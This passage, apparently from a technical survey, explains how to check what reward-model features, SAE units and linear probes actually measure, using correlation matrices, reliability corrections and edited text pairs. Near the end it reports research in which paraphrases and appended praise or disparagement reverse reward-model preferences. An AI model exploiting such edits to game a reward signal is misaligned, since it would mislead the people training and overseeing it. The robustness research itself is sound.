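A reward model could fail in the same way. In the invented matrix below, an attribute head and an SAE unit each measure correctness and verbosity on the same answers.

| | Correctness head | Verbosity head | Correctness unit | Verbosity unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness head | 1 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Verbosity head | 0.70 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
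| Correctness unit | 0.55 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Verbosity unit | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 1 |

The correctness head correlates at 0.70 with the verbosity head but only 0.55 with the other measure of correctness, so the verbosity head is the better predictor of the correctness head's score on a new answer. A developer who computed only the correlation between the two correctness measures would miss this and might reasonably be satisfied with 0.55, which is higher than the 0.40 between measures that share neither concept nor method.

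The simplest account of these correlations splits the variance of each score into four parts. All four measures share 40%, the two measures of each concept share a further 15%, and the two measures from each method share a further 30%. The remaining 15% is unique to each measure. These shares reproduce every correlation in the table: 0.40 + 0.15 = 0.55 for the same concept, and 0.40 + 0.30 = 0.70 for the same method. Only 0.15 of the 0.55 correlation between the two correctness measures is specific to correctness rather than shared with verbosity.

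The 40% is harder to interpret. Correct answers in this sample may really tend to be longer, or the head and the unit may share a bias because they belong to the same network. Campbell and Fiske recognised that methods are seldom fully independent, and that overlap between them raises every correlation across methods, including those for the same concept. They thought one could in practice hope only for evidence of *relative* validity, which here is the margin of 0.15.

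Two concepts are too few to test whether the pattern of correlations among concepts is consistent across methods, because each method yields only one such correlation. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple index for matrices with more concepts. The researcher lists the correlations among the concepts under one method, does the same for another method, and correlates the two lists. A value near 1 means that the correlations follow nearly the same pattern under both methods. The researcher should also compare the averages of the two lists, since one method may inflate all its correlations without changing their order.

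Whether something counts as a concept or a method depends partly on the purpose. Campbell and Fiske examined six tests of memory, comprehension and vocabulary, three with social content and three with abstract content. The social tests failed as measures of "social intelligence", correlating with each other at only 0.23 to 0.31. When Campbell and Fiske instead treated social and abstract content as two methods of measuring the same skills, comprehension (0.48) and vocabulary (0.47) showed some validity. Similarly, verbosity is a nuisance when measuring correctness, but it becomes the target concept if the purpose is to get shorter answers.

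### Agreement does not chain

Developers usually validate a reward feature indirectly. The feature agrees with the labels and the labels agree with the concept, so it seems to follow that the feature agrees with the concept. Correlations support this inference less well than one might expect. If the feature correlates with the labels at $a$, and the labels with the concept at $b$, the correlation between feature and concept can be as low as

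$$ab - \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

With $a = b = 0.8$, this is 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. If each variable is drawn as an arrow, the correlation between two variables is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. A correlation of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. Two arrows that are each 37 degrees from a third can be up to 74 degrees apart, and the cosine of 74 degrees is about 0.28.

Length can produce this result. Let helpfulness $H$ and length $L$ be uncorrelated, each with variance 1, and let the labels be $0.8H + 0.6L$. The labels then correlate with helpfulness at 0.8, a respectable figure for human ratings. A feature equal to $0.28H + 0.96L$ also correlates with the labels at 0.28 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.6 = 0.80, even though it is almost entirely a measure of length.

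If the feature's errors were unrelated to the labels' errors, its correlation with helpfulness would be 0.64, the product of its correlation with the labels and the labels' correlation with helpfulness. Developers can't assume the errors are unrelated, because training rewards a feature for reproducing the labels' errors, and length is easier to detect than helpfulness. Higher correlations limit the problem. If both are 0.9, the feature's correlation with helpfulness must be at least 0.62, but if both are 0.7, it may not be positive.

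### Noise can look like separation

Random error lowers correlations, so two noisy measures of nearly the same thing can look like measures of different things. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation Metrics*, point out that the correlation between two measures cannot be expected to exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Charles Spearman's correction divides by this ceiling to estimate what the correlation would be without the noise:

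$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{xy}}{\sqrt{r_{xx}\, r_{yy}}}$$

Here $r_{xy}$ is the observed correlation, and $r_{xx}$ and $r_{yy}$ are the reliabilities. Suppose ratings of clarity and helpfulness correlate at 0.63, so they share 40% of their variance. If each has a reliability of 0.7, the highest observed correlation possible is 0.7, and the corrected correlation is 0.9. The underlying qualities then share 81% of their variance, so most of the apparent separation between the ratings was noise.

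The formula assumes that the errors in the two ratings are uncorrelated. When one annotator gives both ratings in a single sitting, a careless reading of the answer will affect both. If the errors correlate at 0.5, they contribute 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 to the observed 0.63. Removing that contribution leaves 0.48, which lowers the corrected correlation from 0.9 to 0.69.

The correction also depends on which reliability is used. Rerunning a fixed network on the same text gives a reliability of 1, so there is no correction. A claim about what a *procedure* for finding features measures requires the reliability across training runs, which is much lower for many SAE units.

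Correcting for unreliability cannot fix the problem in the invented matrix. If the heads have reliability $p$ and the units have reliability $q$, the corrected correlation for the same concept is $0.55/\sqrt{pq}$, and the corrected correlations within each method are $0.70/p$ and $0.70/q$. The geometric mean of the last two is $0.70/\sqrt{pq}$, so at least one of them always exceeds the correlation for the same concept.

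Marsh and colleagues build the correction into the matrix by measuring each combination of concept and method with several indicators and estimating the correlations among the factors behind those indicators. They then test each of Campbell and Fiske's rules statistically. They avoid the model that gives every concept and every method its own factor, because it often fails to produce a usable solution, even on data simulated to fit it. Their approach doesn't settle what the factors should be called, because of factor indeterminacy.

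### How far human ratings overlap

For *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), about 1,000 American annotators rated answers from 0 to 4 on five attributes, including helpfulness. (These are not the Wang and colleagues who built ArmoRM.) The table gives the correlation of each of the other four attributes with helpfulness, in this dataset and in its predecessor, HelpSteer. The last column gives annotator agreement in HelpSteer2, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

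| Attribute | With helpfulness, HelpSteer | With helpfulness, HelpSteer2 | Agreement, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.55 |

The annotators clearly distinguished helpfulness from verbosity but hardly distinguished it from correctness. Agreement on helpfulness was also 0.79. If each published score averages three annotators, and we treat agreement as reliability, the averages have a reliability of about 0.92. The correlation of 0.94 between helpfulness and correctness is higher than this reliability should allow, and correcting it for unreliability would give an impossible 1.03. The most likely explanation is that the errors are related, since the same people rated both attributes.

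The agreement figures are somewhat inflated. The HelpSteer2 team raised agreement on helpfulness from 0.47 to 0.79, partly by clarifying the instructions. They also kept only the three annotators who agreed most on each answer, and dropped answers on which the remaining helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points. In all, they and their contractor discarded about half of the annotations, so new annotators would probably agree less.

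The changes between the two datasets show how much these correlations depend on the answers being rated. Coherence became a weaker predictor of helpfulness, probably because nearly all the newer answers were coherent (the average was 3.6 out of 4), so coherence scores varied little. The correlation between verbosity and helpfulness also fell, which the team attributes to annotators being less swayed by verbosity. That may be right, but the newer answers also came from stronger models and were three times as long, so the actual relation between length and quality may have changed.

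A halo effect occurs when a rater's general impression influences ratings of specific qualities. Edward Thorndike described it in 1920, after finding that ratings of teachers' intelligence and of their voices correlated at 0.63. Distinguishing a halo effect from real overlap between qualities requires several raters and a record of who gave which rating. Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026), in *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, could not separate the two. Former management consultants graded 210 reports by AI agents on five criteria, which an expert reviewer had revised to avoid overlap. The correlations between criteria still ranged from 0.45 (data integrity and format) to 0.74 (data integrity and execution), with a mean of 0.60. A single consultant graded each report on all five criteria, so the correlations could reflect real overlap in the reports' qualities or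 the consultant's general impression of each report.

Some of the correlation between criteria probably comes from the reports themselves. One agent, OpenAI's o3, received 35 zeros across seven of its 70 reports. Since there are five criteria, all seven reports must have scored zero on every one. A few complete failures like these raise every correlation in the matrix, however the criteria are related among usable reports. Asthana and colleagues suggest that the rubric measures two or three underlying qualities, but it would be worth repeating the calculation without the failures.

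Xiao and colleagues analyzed ratings from three experts, who had each scored the same machine-written summaries on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Different experts' ratings of coherence correlated at 0.69 to 0.81, and the same expert's ratings of coherence and relevance correlated almost as strongly, at 0.65 to 0.71. Xiao and colleagues concluded that the experts may have been rating the same characteristic when they scored coherence and relevance.

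A more striking failure in their matrix is that the first expert's fluency ratings correlated more strongly with the second expert's *relevance* ratings (0.74) than with the second expert's fluency ratings (0.53). A halo effect within one rater can't explain a correlation between two people's ratings. Either the summaries that read well also tended to be relevant, or the experts understood the words differently. A four-factor model still fitted these ratings very well, so checking the fit would not have revealed the problem.

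### Language models as judges

Developers increasingly ask a language model for the ratings, which adds another method with its own biases. Xiao and colleagues tested G-Eval, a set of prompts that had GPT-4 score summaries on each quality separately. Across 17 summarisation systems, its coherence score had a rank correlation of 0.75 with both the experts' fluency ratings and their relevance ratings, but only 0.65 with their coherence ratings. The gap of 0.10 could easily be chance, because it amounts to about seven of the 136 possible pairs of systems changing order. It is safer to conclude only that the coherence score did not correlate more strongly with the experts' coherence ratings than with the other two.

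The GPT-4 of 2023 was much weaker than today's models, but *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (Hong and Potteiger, 2026) found a similar pattern with GPT-4.1. The model read 8,880 customer-support conversations and scored each for overall satisfaction, for satisfaction with the agent, the outcome and the product, and for the customer's effort. The five scores correlated with each other at 0.84 to 0.94. The overall, agent and outcome scores each correlated at only about 0.65 with the customers' own ratings, and adding the separate scores to the overall score did not predict those ratings any better. These correlations are close to those in the invented matrix, but the gap between correlations within a method and those across methods is even larger.

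Hong and Potteiger also report that the overall correlation rises to 0.91 when they exclude conversations where the model's and customer's ratings differed by two points or more. Excluding disagreements would raise the correlation between almost any two measures. They acknowledge that this is not a validation, and it would be one only if the model could identify the doubtful conversations without seeing the customer's rating.

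The format of a test can have a similar effect. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong et al., 2026) compared the rankings of 53 language models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks of the same capability, such as reasoning, often correlated no more highly with each other than with benchmarks of different capabilities. Sometimes benchmarks with the same format correlated more highly than benchmarks for the same concept. Rankings on one popular test of social bias resembled those on reasoning tests more than those on other bias tests.

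Desai and colleagues also found weak correlations among safety benchmarks that supposedly measure the same thing. They avoid concluding that the benchmarks are invalid, because two teams may have meant different things by "safety", just as annotators may mean different things by "helpful". A low correlation between two measures of one concept shows that they are not interchangeable, but it does not show which one is wrong.

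### Attribute heads that share a network

A reward model's attribute heads inherit any overlap in the ratings and can add more. Two heads $u$ and $v$ read the same internal state $h$, so the covariance of their scores over a set of answers is

$$\operatorname{cov}(u \cdot h,\; v \cdot h) = u^{\top} \Sigma\, v$$

where $\Sigma$ contains the variances and covariances of the entries of $h$. Even heads at right angles can correlate strongly. If one head reads only the first entry of $h$ and another only the second, the cosine between them is 0, but their scores correlate at 0.7 whenever the two entries do. The cosines that Nadaf computed for directions in Skywork and ArmoRM are therefore no substitute for correlations over answers.

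Most of ArmoRM's heads correlated with verbosity, which may be because they share a hidden state. If training on comparisons had made length prominent in that state, every head could have picked up length from it. But the ratings may also have favoured long answers, and the longer answers may have been better. The correlations among the heads cannot distinguish these explanations.

Wang and colleagues applied a correction to ArmoRM that guarantees the corrected heads have zero rank correlation with the verbosity head on UltraFeedback, a public collection of rated answers. This result is therefore not evidence that the corrected heads are free of verbosity. That evidence has to come from a measure of verbosity that the correction did not use.

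The invented matrix illustrates such a check. Subtracting 0.7 times the verbosity head from the correctness head gives a corrected head whose correlation with the verbosity head is exactly zero. Its correlation with the verbosity *unit*, which played no part in the correction, falls from 0.40 to 0.02. Its correlation with the correctness unit also falls, from 0.55 to 0.38. The correction therefore separates the two concepts better but weakens the agreement between the two measures of correctness. If longer answers really are more often correct, the correction has also removed some information about correctness.

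Training the heads together is a further possible source of overlap. Zhang and colleagues, whose version of the Bradley–Terry objective opened the discussion of reward models, train an overall head and several attribute heads at the same time, and let both kinds of training shape the internal state. They prove that the average attribute score $r_m$ then has a floor that rises with the overall score $r_s$:

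$$r_m \ge c\, r_s - \varepsilon$$

The proof assumes, among other things, that attribute ratings and overall preferences are positively related. Zhang and colleagues see this link as a benefit, because an assistant trained on the overall score should then do well on the attributes too. But it also makes the heads harder to validate, since agreement between an attribute head and the overall head may come from the joint training. The strength of the link depends on $\varepsilon$. The theorem assumes bounded internal states, and for bounded scores some large enough $\varepsilon$ always satisfies the inequality, so the theorem alone does not show that the overlap is large.

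A well-chosen sample can help show whether two heads correlate because the concepts occur together or because of how they are measured. A developer could take maths problems with known solutions and collect equal numbers of short correct, long correct, short incorrect and long incorrect answers, so that correctness and length are unrelated in the sample. Any remaining correlation between the correctness and verbosity heads must then come from the heads, or from some other property that affects both, such as tone. This works less well for helpfulness and correctness, because incorrect answers are seldom helpful and the developer would struggle to find enough that are. Some of the 0.94 correlation between helpfulness and correctness in HelpSteer2 probably reflects this real overlap, which better ratings would not remove.

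### Four feelings, two methods and eight models

None of these reward-model studies fills in a whole matrix, but Martorell and Bianchi (2026) come close for ordinary language models in *Don't Ask*. They measured four concepts (wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity) in eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They asked each model to rate, for example, how happy it was from 0 to 9. They also used a linear probe, built by comparing the model's internal states when it was told to act happy with those when it was told to act sad. They took both measurements at every turn of 100 ten-turn conversations per model.

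Martorell and Bianchi first checked the probes without using the ratings. When they told a model to respond in, say, the happiest way possible and then deleted the instruction, the probe scored the response higher than one written under the opposite instruction. This held for all 32 combinations of model and concept, and the difference was significant in 31. As they acknowledge, the probes may still measure the feeling a text expresses rather than any state of the model.

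The probe scores and the models' ratings were only weakly related for the response the model had just written. Averaged over the eight models, a one-standard-deviation difference in the probe score went with a difference of only 0.02 to 0.11 standard deviations in the rating, depending on the concept. The relationship was stronger, at 0.09 to 0.33, at the point where the model was about to answer the rating question. But that question had shifted the probe score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, so the ratings agreed best with a state that the measurement had changed. A question about the length of the last response shifted the score by just as much.

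The matrix also shows poor separation between concepts. Ratings of different concepts had a mean correlation of 0.23, higher than the correlation of either the focus or the impulsivity ratings with their own probes (0.09 for each). Probe scores for different concepts were nearly uncorrelated, with a mean of −0.10 before the question and 0.02 after it. The overlap among the ratings therefore seems to come from how the models produce ratings, not from the states the probes detect.

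A rating was more strongly associated with its own probe than with any of the other three in only 9 of the 32 combinations, compared with 8 expected by chance. In Llama 3.1 8B, the wellbeing rating had an association of 0.77 with the interest probe but only 0.10 with the wellbeing probe. However, in a more sensitive test that compared the size of the associations with those from shuffled probes, the associations were somewhat more specific to each rating's own probe than chance would predict.

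Ratings from larger models overlapped less with each other but were no more specific to the right probe. A developer who looked only at the correlations among ratings would have concluded that the larger models' self-reports were more valid. A developer could make the same mistake with attribute heads, since heads that correlate less with one another do not necessarily track their own concepts any better.

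The study also shows how a third variable, here the turn number, can distort a correlation. Over the ten turns, the ratings of wellbeing, interest and focus rose while the matching probe scores fell. After Martorell and Bianchi adjusted for the turn, 13 of the 32 associations between the rating and the earlier probe score were significantly positive. Without the adjustment, 7 were significantly positive and 11 were significantly negative. In reward models, the arbitrary level of each prompt's scores can distort correlations in the same way.

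### When "good reasoning" means a finished answer

A matrix can reveal confusion only between the concepts it includes, and a researcher may not have thought to include the relevant one. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* shows how simple measures of the text can help. The study used answers a language model wrote during reinforcement learning, each with a reward between −1 and 3. The researchers labelled 1,000 answers with a reward of at least 2 "good reasoning" and 1,000 with a reward of at most 0.5 "bad reasoning". They then trained an SAE with 16,384 units on Llama 3.1 8B's internal states for these texts.

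The researchers measured separation with the silhouette score, which compares each text's distance from its own class with its distance from the other class. The score is near 1 for tight, well-separated clusters and near 0 when the classes are mixed. It was 0.005 with all 16,384 units. It rose to 0.79 after they kept only the units that individually separated the classes and compressed these with UMAP, which maps high-dimensional data onto a few dimensions.

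A text classifier that used only word and phrase frequencies, with no access to the SAE, also separated the classes. Its AUROC was 0.83 in cross-validation and 0.75 on held-out answers, and removing digits and the words that mark a final answer hardly changed the cross-validated figure. Answer length, whether the model had closed its reasoning section, and whether it had boxed its final answer were together enough to reach 0.70, though this figure varied by about ±0.20 between splits of the data. 99% of the good answers and 69% of the bad ones had a boxed result, a difference that would give an AUROC of 0.65 by itself.

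Like a control task for a probe, the classifier shows how much someone could achieve without the feature. The researchers conclude that the SAE units mostly separate complete solutions from incomplete ones, rather than good reasoning from bad. This is the most likely reading, but the published figures do not quite prove it. The silhouette of 0.79 and the AUROC of 0.83 are on different scales, and the study reports no held-out AUROC for the selected units, so the units might contain some information about reasoning that the text classifier misses.

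The jump from 0.005 to 0.79 is also misleading because the researchers chose the units and measured the separation on the same texts. A calculation with random numbers shows how this inflates a result. If 2,000 texts are split arbitrarily into two classes of 1,000 and each text has 16,384 random features, some features will differ between the classes by chance. The sum of the 50 that differ most, with signs flipped so that they all point the same way, will separate the classes with an AUROC of about 0.77. On new texts, its AUROC will be 0.5 because the chance differences will not recur.

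Such luck cannot explain the whole result. When the researchers repeated the procedure with an SAE that others had trained on ordinary text, no units passed the selection threshold, and even the 50 units that differed most between the classes gave a silhouette of only 0.02. The high score therefore also depended on training the dictionary on the same 2,000 answers. Training a dictionary on similar answers that were not selected by reward would show whether the reward mattered, but the researchers left that for later.

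The researchers could remove the inflation by selecting units on half of the answers and computing the silhouette on the other half, with a dictionary trained on neither. The confound would remain, because finished answers would differ from unfinished ones in the held-out half too. To test for reasoning, they would have to compare high-reward and low-reward answers that are similar in length and all have a closed reasoning section and a boxed result.

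## Experiments that edit the text and watch the feature

Ordinary data may contain few answers that match in length and completeness but differ in reasoning quality. Researchers can create such comparisons by editing texts. They change a nuisance property while trying to keep the concept the same, and record how much the feature's score changes.

### Two scores with perfect accuracy

Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gives a two-line proof that accuracy on held-out labels cannot replace this experiment. Let the concept $T$ and the nuisance $N$ each be 0 or 1, and compare two scores:

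$$s_1 = T, \qquad s_2 = T + \alpha N \quad (0 < \alpha < 1)$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.6, texts with the concept get 1 or 1.6 on the second score, and texts without it get 0 or 0.6. Every text with the concept still ranks above every text without it, so both scores have an AUROC of 1. But an edit that changes only $N$ moves the second score by 0.6 and leaves the first unchanged. More held-out texts would not reveal this difference, because AUROC depends only on the ranking.

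A researcher could also expose the difference by comparing the scores of unedited texts with the same $T$ and different $N$. But those texts may differ in many other ways, whereas an edited pair shares most of its wording.

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) had already shown in *Probing the Probes* that accurate probes can track the wrong thing. They deliberately built probes that exploited spurious correlations, and these were almost as accurate as standard ones. Klein measured how much this problem varies among probes that were not designed to have it.

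### Four concepts and their nuisances

The study pairs each concept with a nuisance that might plausibly leak into its score.

| Texts | Concept | Nuisance | Edited pairs | Pairs that passed both judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Sentiment about the service | Sentiment about the food | 210 | 41% |
| Biographies | Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 1,561 | 93% |
| Product reviews | Negative sentiment | Negation ("not", "never") | 1,427 | 58% |
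| Product reviews | Negative sentiment | First person ("I", "my") | 1,083 | 68% |

The edited restaurant reviews come from *CEBaB* (2022), a dataset in which people rewrote reviews to change the sentiment about one aspect of the restaurant, and other people labelled the results. A language model made the other edits, swapping pronouns, gendered nouns and first names in the biographies and replacing short phrases in the product reviews, such as "doesn't work" with "fails".

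Two judge models then compared each edited text with its original, without knowing which was which or what was supposed to have changed. Klein kept a pair only if both judges found that the concept was unchanged, that there was no other major change in meaning, and that the edited text was no less fluent. Both judges also had to find that the nuisance had changed, except in the product reviews, where Klein checked this with a word list. For comparison, placebo edits replaced neutral words with synonyms and changed neither the concept nor the nuisance.

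Klein trained the linear probes on the internal states of two frozen language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, at seven depths. Three standard methods with various settings gave 70 probes per concept and model. In the training data, the nuisance agreed with the concept in 50%, 70% or 90% of texts. At 50% the two are unrelated, and at 90% the nuisance alone predicts the concept with an AUROC of 0.9.

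Nuisance sensitivity, which Klein writes as $CF_N$, is the average movement of the score under nuisance edits, relative to the distance between the classes:

$$CF_N = \frac{\text{mean change in } s \text{ when only } N \text{ changes}}{\text{mean } s \text{ when } T=1 \;-\; \text{mean } s \text{ when } T=0}$$

A change counts as positive if it goes in the direction expected from the training correlation. A value of 0 means a nuisance edit has no net effect, and a value of 1 means it moves the score as far as a change of class does.

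The denominator comes from texts in which $T$ and $N$ are unrelated, because a positive correlation between them would make the score look less sensitive to the nuisance than it is. In unrelated texts, the gap between the classes for the score $T + 0.6N$ is 1, so the sensitivity is correctly 0.6. If the nuisance agreed with the concept in 90% of the texts, the gap would grow to 1.48 and the sensitivity would appear to be only 0.41.

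### Equally accurate probes, different sensitivities

On restaurant reviews with the 90% correlation, the best Qwen probe for service had an AUROC of 0.966, and nine probes were statistically equivalent to it within a margin of 0.01. Their sensitivity to food ranged from 0.54 to 0.83, so rewriting only the reviewer's opinion of the food could move the "service" score most of the way to the opposite class. For Gemma, the range was 0.25 to 0.63.

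The other Qwen probes were less sensitive to edits, but their sensitivity still varied. Gender edits moved equally accurate occupation scores by 0.09 to 0.42 of the gap between surgeon and nurse scores. The ranges were 0.11 to 0.22 for first-person wording and 0.03 to 0.12 for negation.

More accurate probes were not reliably less sensitive. The rank correlation between accuracy and sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to +0.38 depending on the setting. Checking that a probe responded to its own concept did not identify the less sensitive probes either. On restaurant reviews, every near-best probe moved by 0.84 to 1.19 of the gap when an edit changed the sentiment about the service, but sensitivity to food ranged from −0.10 to 0.89. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, all of these probes had excellent convergent evidence, but it provided almost no information about their discriminant validity.

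In the two sets of product reviews, the probes picked up the correlation in their training data, whether or not it existed in ordinary reviews. Klein gave negation and first-person wording the same 90% correlation in the training data, and the median sensitivity was 0.05 to 0.06 for negation and 0.12 to 0.17 for first-person wording. The probes were more sensitive to first-person wording even though it is about equally common in ordinary negative and positive reviews, whereas negation appears in 64% of the negative ones and 30% of the positive ones.

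Training on data where the concept and nuisance were unrelated removed most of the systematic effect. Near-best probes then had sensitivities within 0.08 of zero on biographies and product reviews. On restaurant reviews, the Qwen probes still ranged from 0.02 to 0.28, and even the low values understated the movement because increases and decreases cancelled out. The median probe had a net shift of 0.07 but an average absolute shift of 0.25. Placebo edits gave 0.06, but they changed less text than the human rewrites, which may explain part of the difference.

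Balanced data could not fully separate food from service, probably because the language models represent them similarly. Their directions had cosine similarities of 0.65 to 0.83, so a probe that follows the difference between good and bad service will also respond to food.

### Choosing a less sensitive probe

Most developers don't have thousands of checked edits, but they may have labels for a nuisance that worries them. Klein tried using such labels to select probes by their AUROC on texts where the concept and nuisance disagree. For helpfulness and length, those would be short helpful answers and long unhelpful ones. The table shows the sensitivity of the selected Qwen probes after training with the 90% correlation. For the last column, the candidates also included "nuisance-erased" probes, which are fitted to the concept after removing the directions along which texts of the same class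 differ by nuisance.

| Texts and nuisance | Most accurate probe | Best on disagreeing texts | Best on disagreeing texts, erased probes allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews, food | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Biographies, gender | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Product reviews, negation | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Product reviews, first person | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

The cost was small. Across both models, average AUROC fell by at most 0.012 without erased probes and 0.007 with them.

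A high AUROC on disagreeing texts does not prove that a probe measures only the concept. The score $T + 0.6N$ ranks those texts perfectly, and so does $-N$, which contains no information about the concept except through how the texts were chosen. The rule seems to work because real scores are noisy, so any reliance on the nuisance causes some mistakes when the nuisance disagrees with the concept.

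Like the multitrait-multimethod matrix, the rule covers only nuisances that someone has thought to include. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that reward models have several distinct biases, including biases towards overconfidence, agreement with the user and redundant whitespace. Klein tested only linear probes on ordinary language models, one nuisance at a time, so the size of the problem for SAE units or reward heads is unknown. The results also show only what a score tracks in the text, not whether the network uses it.

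### Rewriting an answer twice

Editing experiments on reward models usually measure the final reward. Comparing the average rewards of long and short answers is a naive way to measure how much a reward model values length. If longer answers also tend to be better or tidier, the difference will include the effects of those qualities.

A language model could instead rewrite each answer to be longer or shorter, with instructions to change nothing else. But language models also tend to tidy text as they rewrite it. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, correct for this by rewriting the text a second time, back to its original length, and comparing the two rewrites, so that any tidying affects both.

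One example tests whether starting with a vowel changes a film review's reward, which it should not. The original review starts with a vowel, is full of typing errors, and gets −7.6. GPT-4o's first rewrite starts with a consonant and gets −5.6, but it also corrects the typing errors. The second rewrite starts with a vowel again, without the errors, and also gets −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that an initial vowel lowers the reward by two points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect, zero.

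The general argument treats the reward as a sum. Let $a_1$ and $a_0$ be the contributions of the text with and without the attribute, including everything the rewriter leaves alone. Let $e$ be the contribution of qualities that the rewriter may change by accident, such as spelling. For an answer that starts with the attribute, the two methods give

$$\text{one rewrite: } (a_1 + e_{\text{original}}) - (a_0 + e_{\text{first}}) = (a_1 - a_0) + (e_{\text{original}} - e_{\text{first}})$$

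$$\text{two rewrites: } (a_1 + e_{\text{second}}) - (a_0 + e_{\text{first}}) = (a_1 - a_0) + (e_{\text{second}} - e_{\text{first}})$$

The last bracket in the second line averages to zero if accidental changes follow the same distribution in both directions. Reber and colleagues prove that their estimate is then unbiased if the accidental changes also affect the reward by the same amount whether or not the attribute is present. Individual rewrites can still be poor, because the effects of their accidental changes only have to cancel on average.

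They tested this by adding typos to more and more of the words in reviews that start with a vowel. The naive and single-rewrite estimates moved steadily away from zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it. They also estimated the effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM's reward while making helpful answers increasingly complex. The naive estimate grew with the correlation between helpfulness and complexity, although the reward model had not changed. The double-rewrite estimate remained nearly constant.

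### How much do reward models value length?

Reber and colleagues found that, on several leading reward models, naive estimates were much larger than theirs for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller for positive sentiment. They suggest that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. They also compared a reward model with a later one designed to reduce length bias. The reduction in bias was smaller than it had seemed, and the new model may have started to penalise complexity.

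Eight randomly sampled answers in their appendix, all explanations for non-experts scored by ArmoRM, illustrate the difference. When the originals are compared with single rewrites, the longer version scores 0.019 higher on average. When the two rewrites are compared, the longer one scores only 0.002 higher on average, and the shorter one scores higher in three of the eight cases. One original is an untidy list of the advantages of solid-state drives. Lengthening it raised its reward from 0.134 to 0.174, but shortening it again lowered the reward only to 0.163, so about three quarters of the gain was not due to length. Much of that probably came from cleaner formatting. Eight answers are too few to estimate the effect, but they show how large the error from a single rewrite can be.

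These results do not rule out length bias, because they cover only a few reward models and particular kinds of added text. Adding useful details tests something different from adding padding. *RATE*'s method is cheap. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) uses a similar design, comparing a rewritten answer with a shortened version of that rewrite.

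### Asking people about the edited pairs

A reward model's response to an edit may be correct, because people may prefer the edited answer too. To check this, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used double rewriting to make answers longer, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer. They had three people judge each of 100 pairs per attribute, then compared the majority's choices with those of four reward models and three language models acting as judges.

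The reward models chose the list-like answer 89.5% of the time, but people usually preferred it too, and the models disagreed with them on only about 15% of these pairs. For technical language and vagueness, the models disagreed with people more than half the time. Without human judgments, the preference for list-like answers would have looked like the biggest problem.

Matching overall rates can also mislead. The reward models chose flattering answers about as often as people did but disagreed with the majority on 40.6% of the pairs, not far below the 50% expected if two judges each chose the flattering answer at random half the time. The 40.6% may be somewhat too high because people could call a pair a tie, which counted as not preferring the edited answer.

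If a reward model is supposed to follow people's preferences, these disagreements are evidence against it. They are weaker evidence against a helpfulness feature, because the participants stated overall preferences. Someone could find a technical answer just as helpful and still prefer a plainer one.

### Paraphrases that reverse a preference

Edits can also test whether a reward model's preferences stay the same after changes that should not matter. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) starts with pairs of answers that a reward model ranks correctly and looks for edits that reverse the ranking without changing the substance of either answer. Some edits paraphrase both answers, and others append a phrase that praises the worse answer or disparages the better one. The table gives the share of initially correct rankings that the researchers reversed.

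| Reward model | Harmlessness, paraphrase | Harmlessness, appended phrase | Truthfulness, paraphrase | Truthfulness, appended phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 41.0% | 36.0% | 63.1% | 85.0% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 4B | 37.8% | 33.1% | 64.1% | 71.9% |
| Beaver 7B | 53.2% | 76.0% | 60.0% | 99.4% |

The researchers searched for edits that would cause a reversal and could try several times per pair. The percentages therefore measure how often such an edit exists, and a random paraphrase would cause a reversal less often. *reWordBench* (2025) covers a broader range of edits, with 28 transformations of reward-model inputs, including ordinary paraphrases.

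The truthfulness results need particular care because, before any editing, both Skywork models agreed with the labels on only 28.4% of the pairs, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Either the models preferred false answers or the labels were poor. The researchers produced the labels partly with an automatic measure of similarity to reference answers. The reversal rates cover only the minority of pairs on which model and label agreed.

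It is also unclear whether all the edits preserved what people care about. The study's definition of instability requires that people still prefer the same answer after the edit, but the researchers report no human check of this. In one published example, a sober reply to someone who drinks to relax becomes one that opens with "Wow" and calls alcohol the person's "go-to". The advice is the same, but a reader could reasonably like the new version less. Appending a warning that an answer may be harmful adds a new claim, so a reward model that lowers the score gives weight to an unsupported statement rather than ignoring the text's meaning.

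### SAE features that shift with the edits

To see what changed inside the reward models, the researchers trained SAEs with 16,384 units on each model's internal states. They averaged each unit's activation over an answer and took the difference between the two answers in a pair. On the Llama-based Skywork model, a classifier given these differences distinguished paraphrased harmlessness pairs with reversed preferences from unedited pairs with 94.6% accuracy. With averaged internal states instead of SAE units, its accuracy was 50.9%, about chance.

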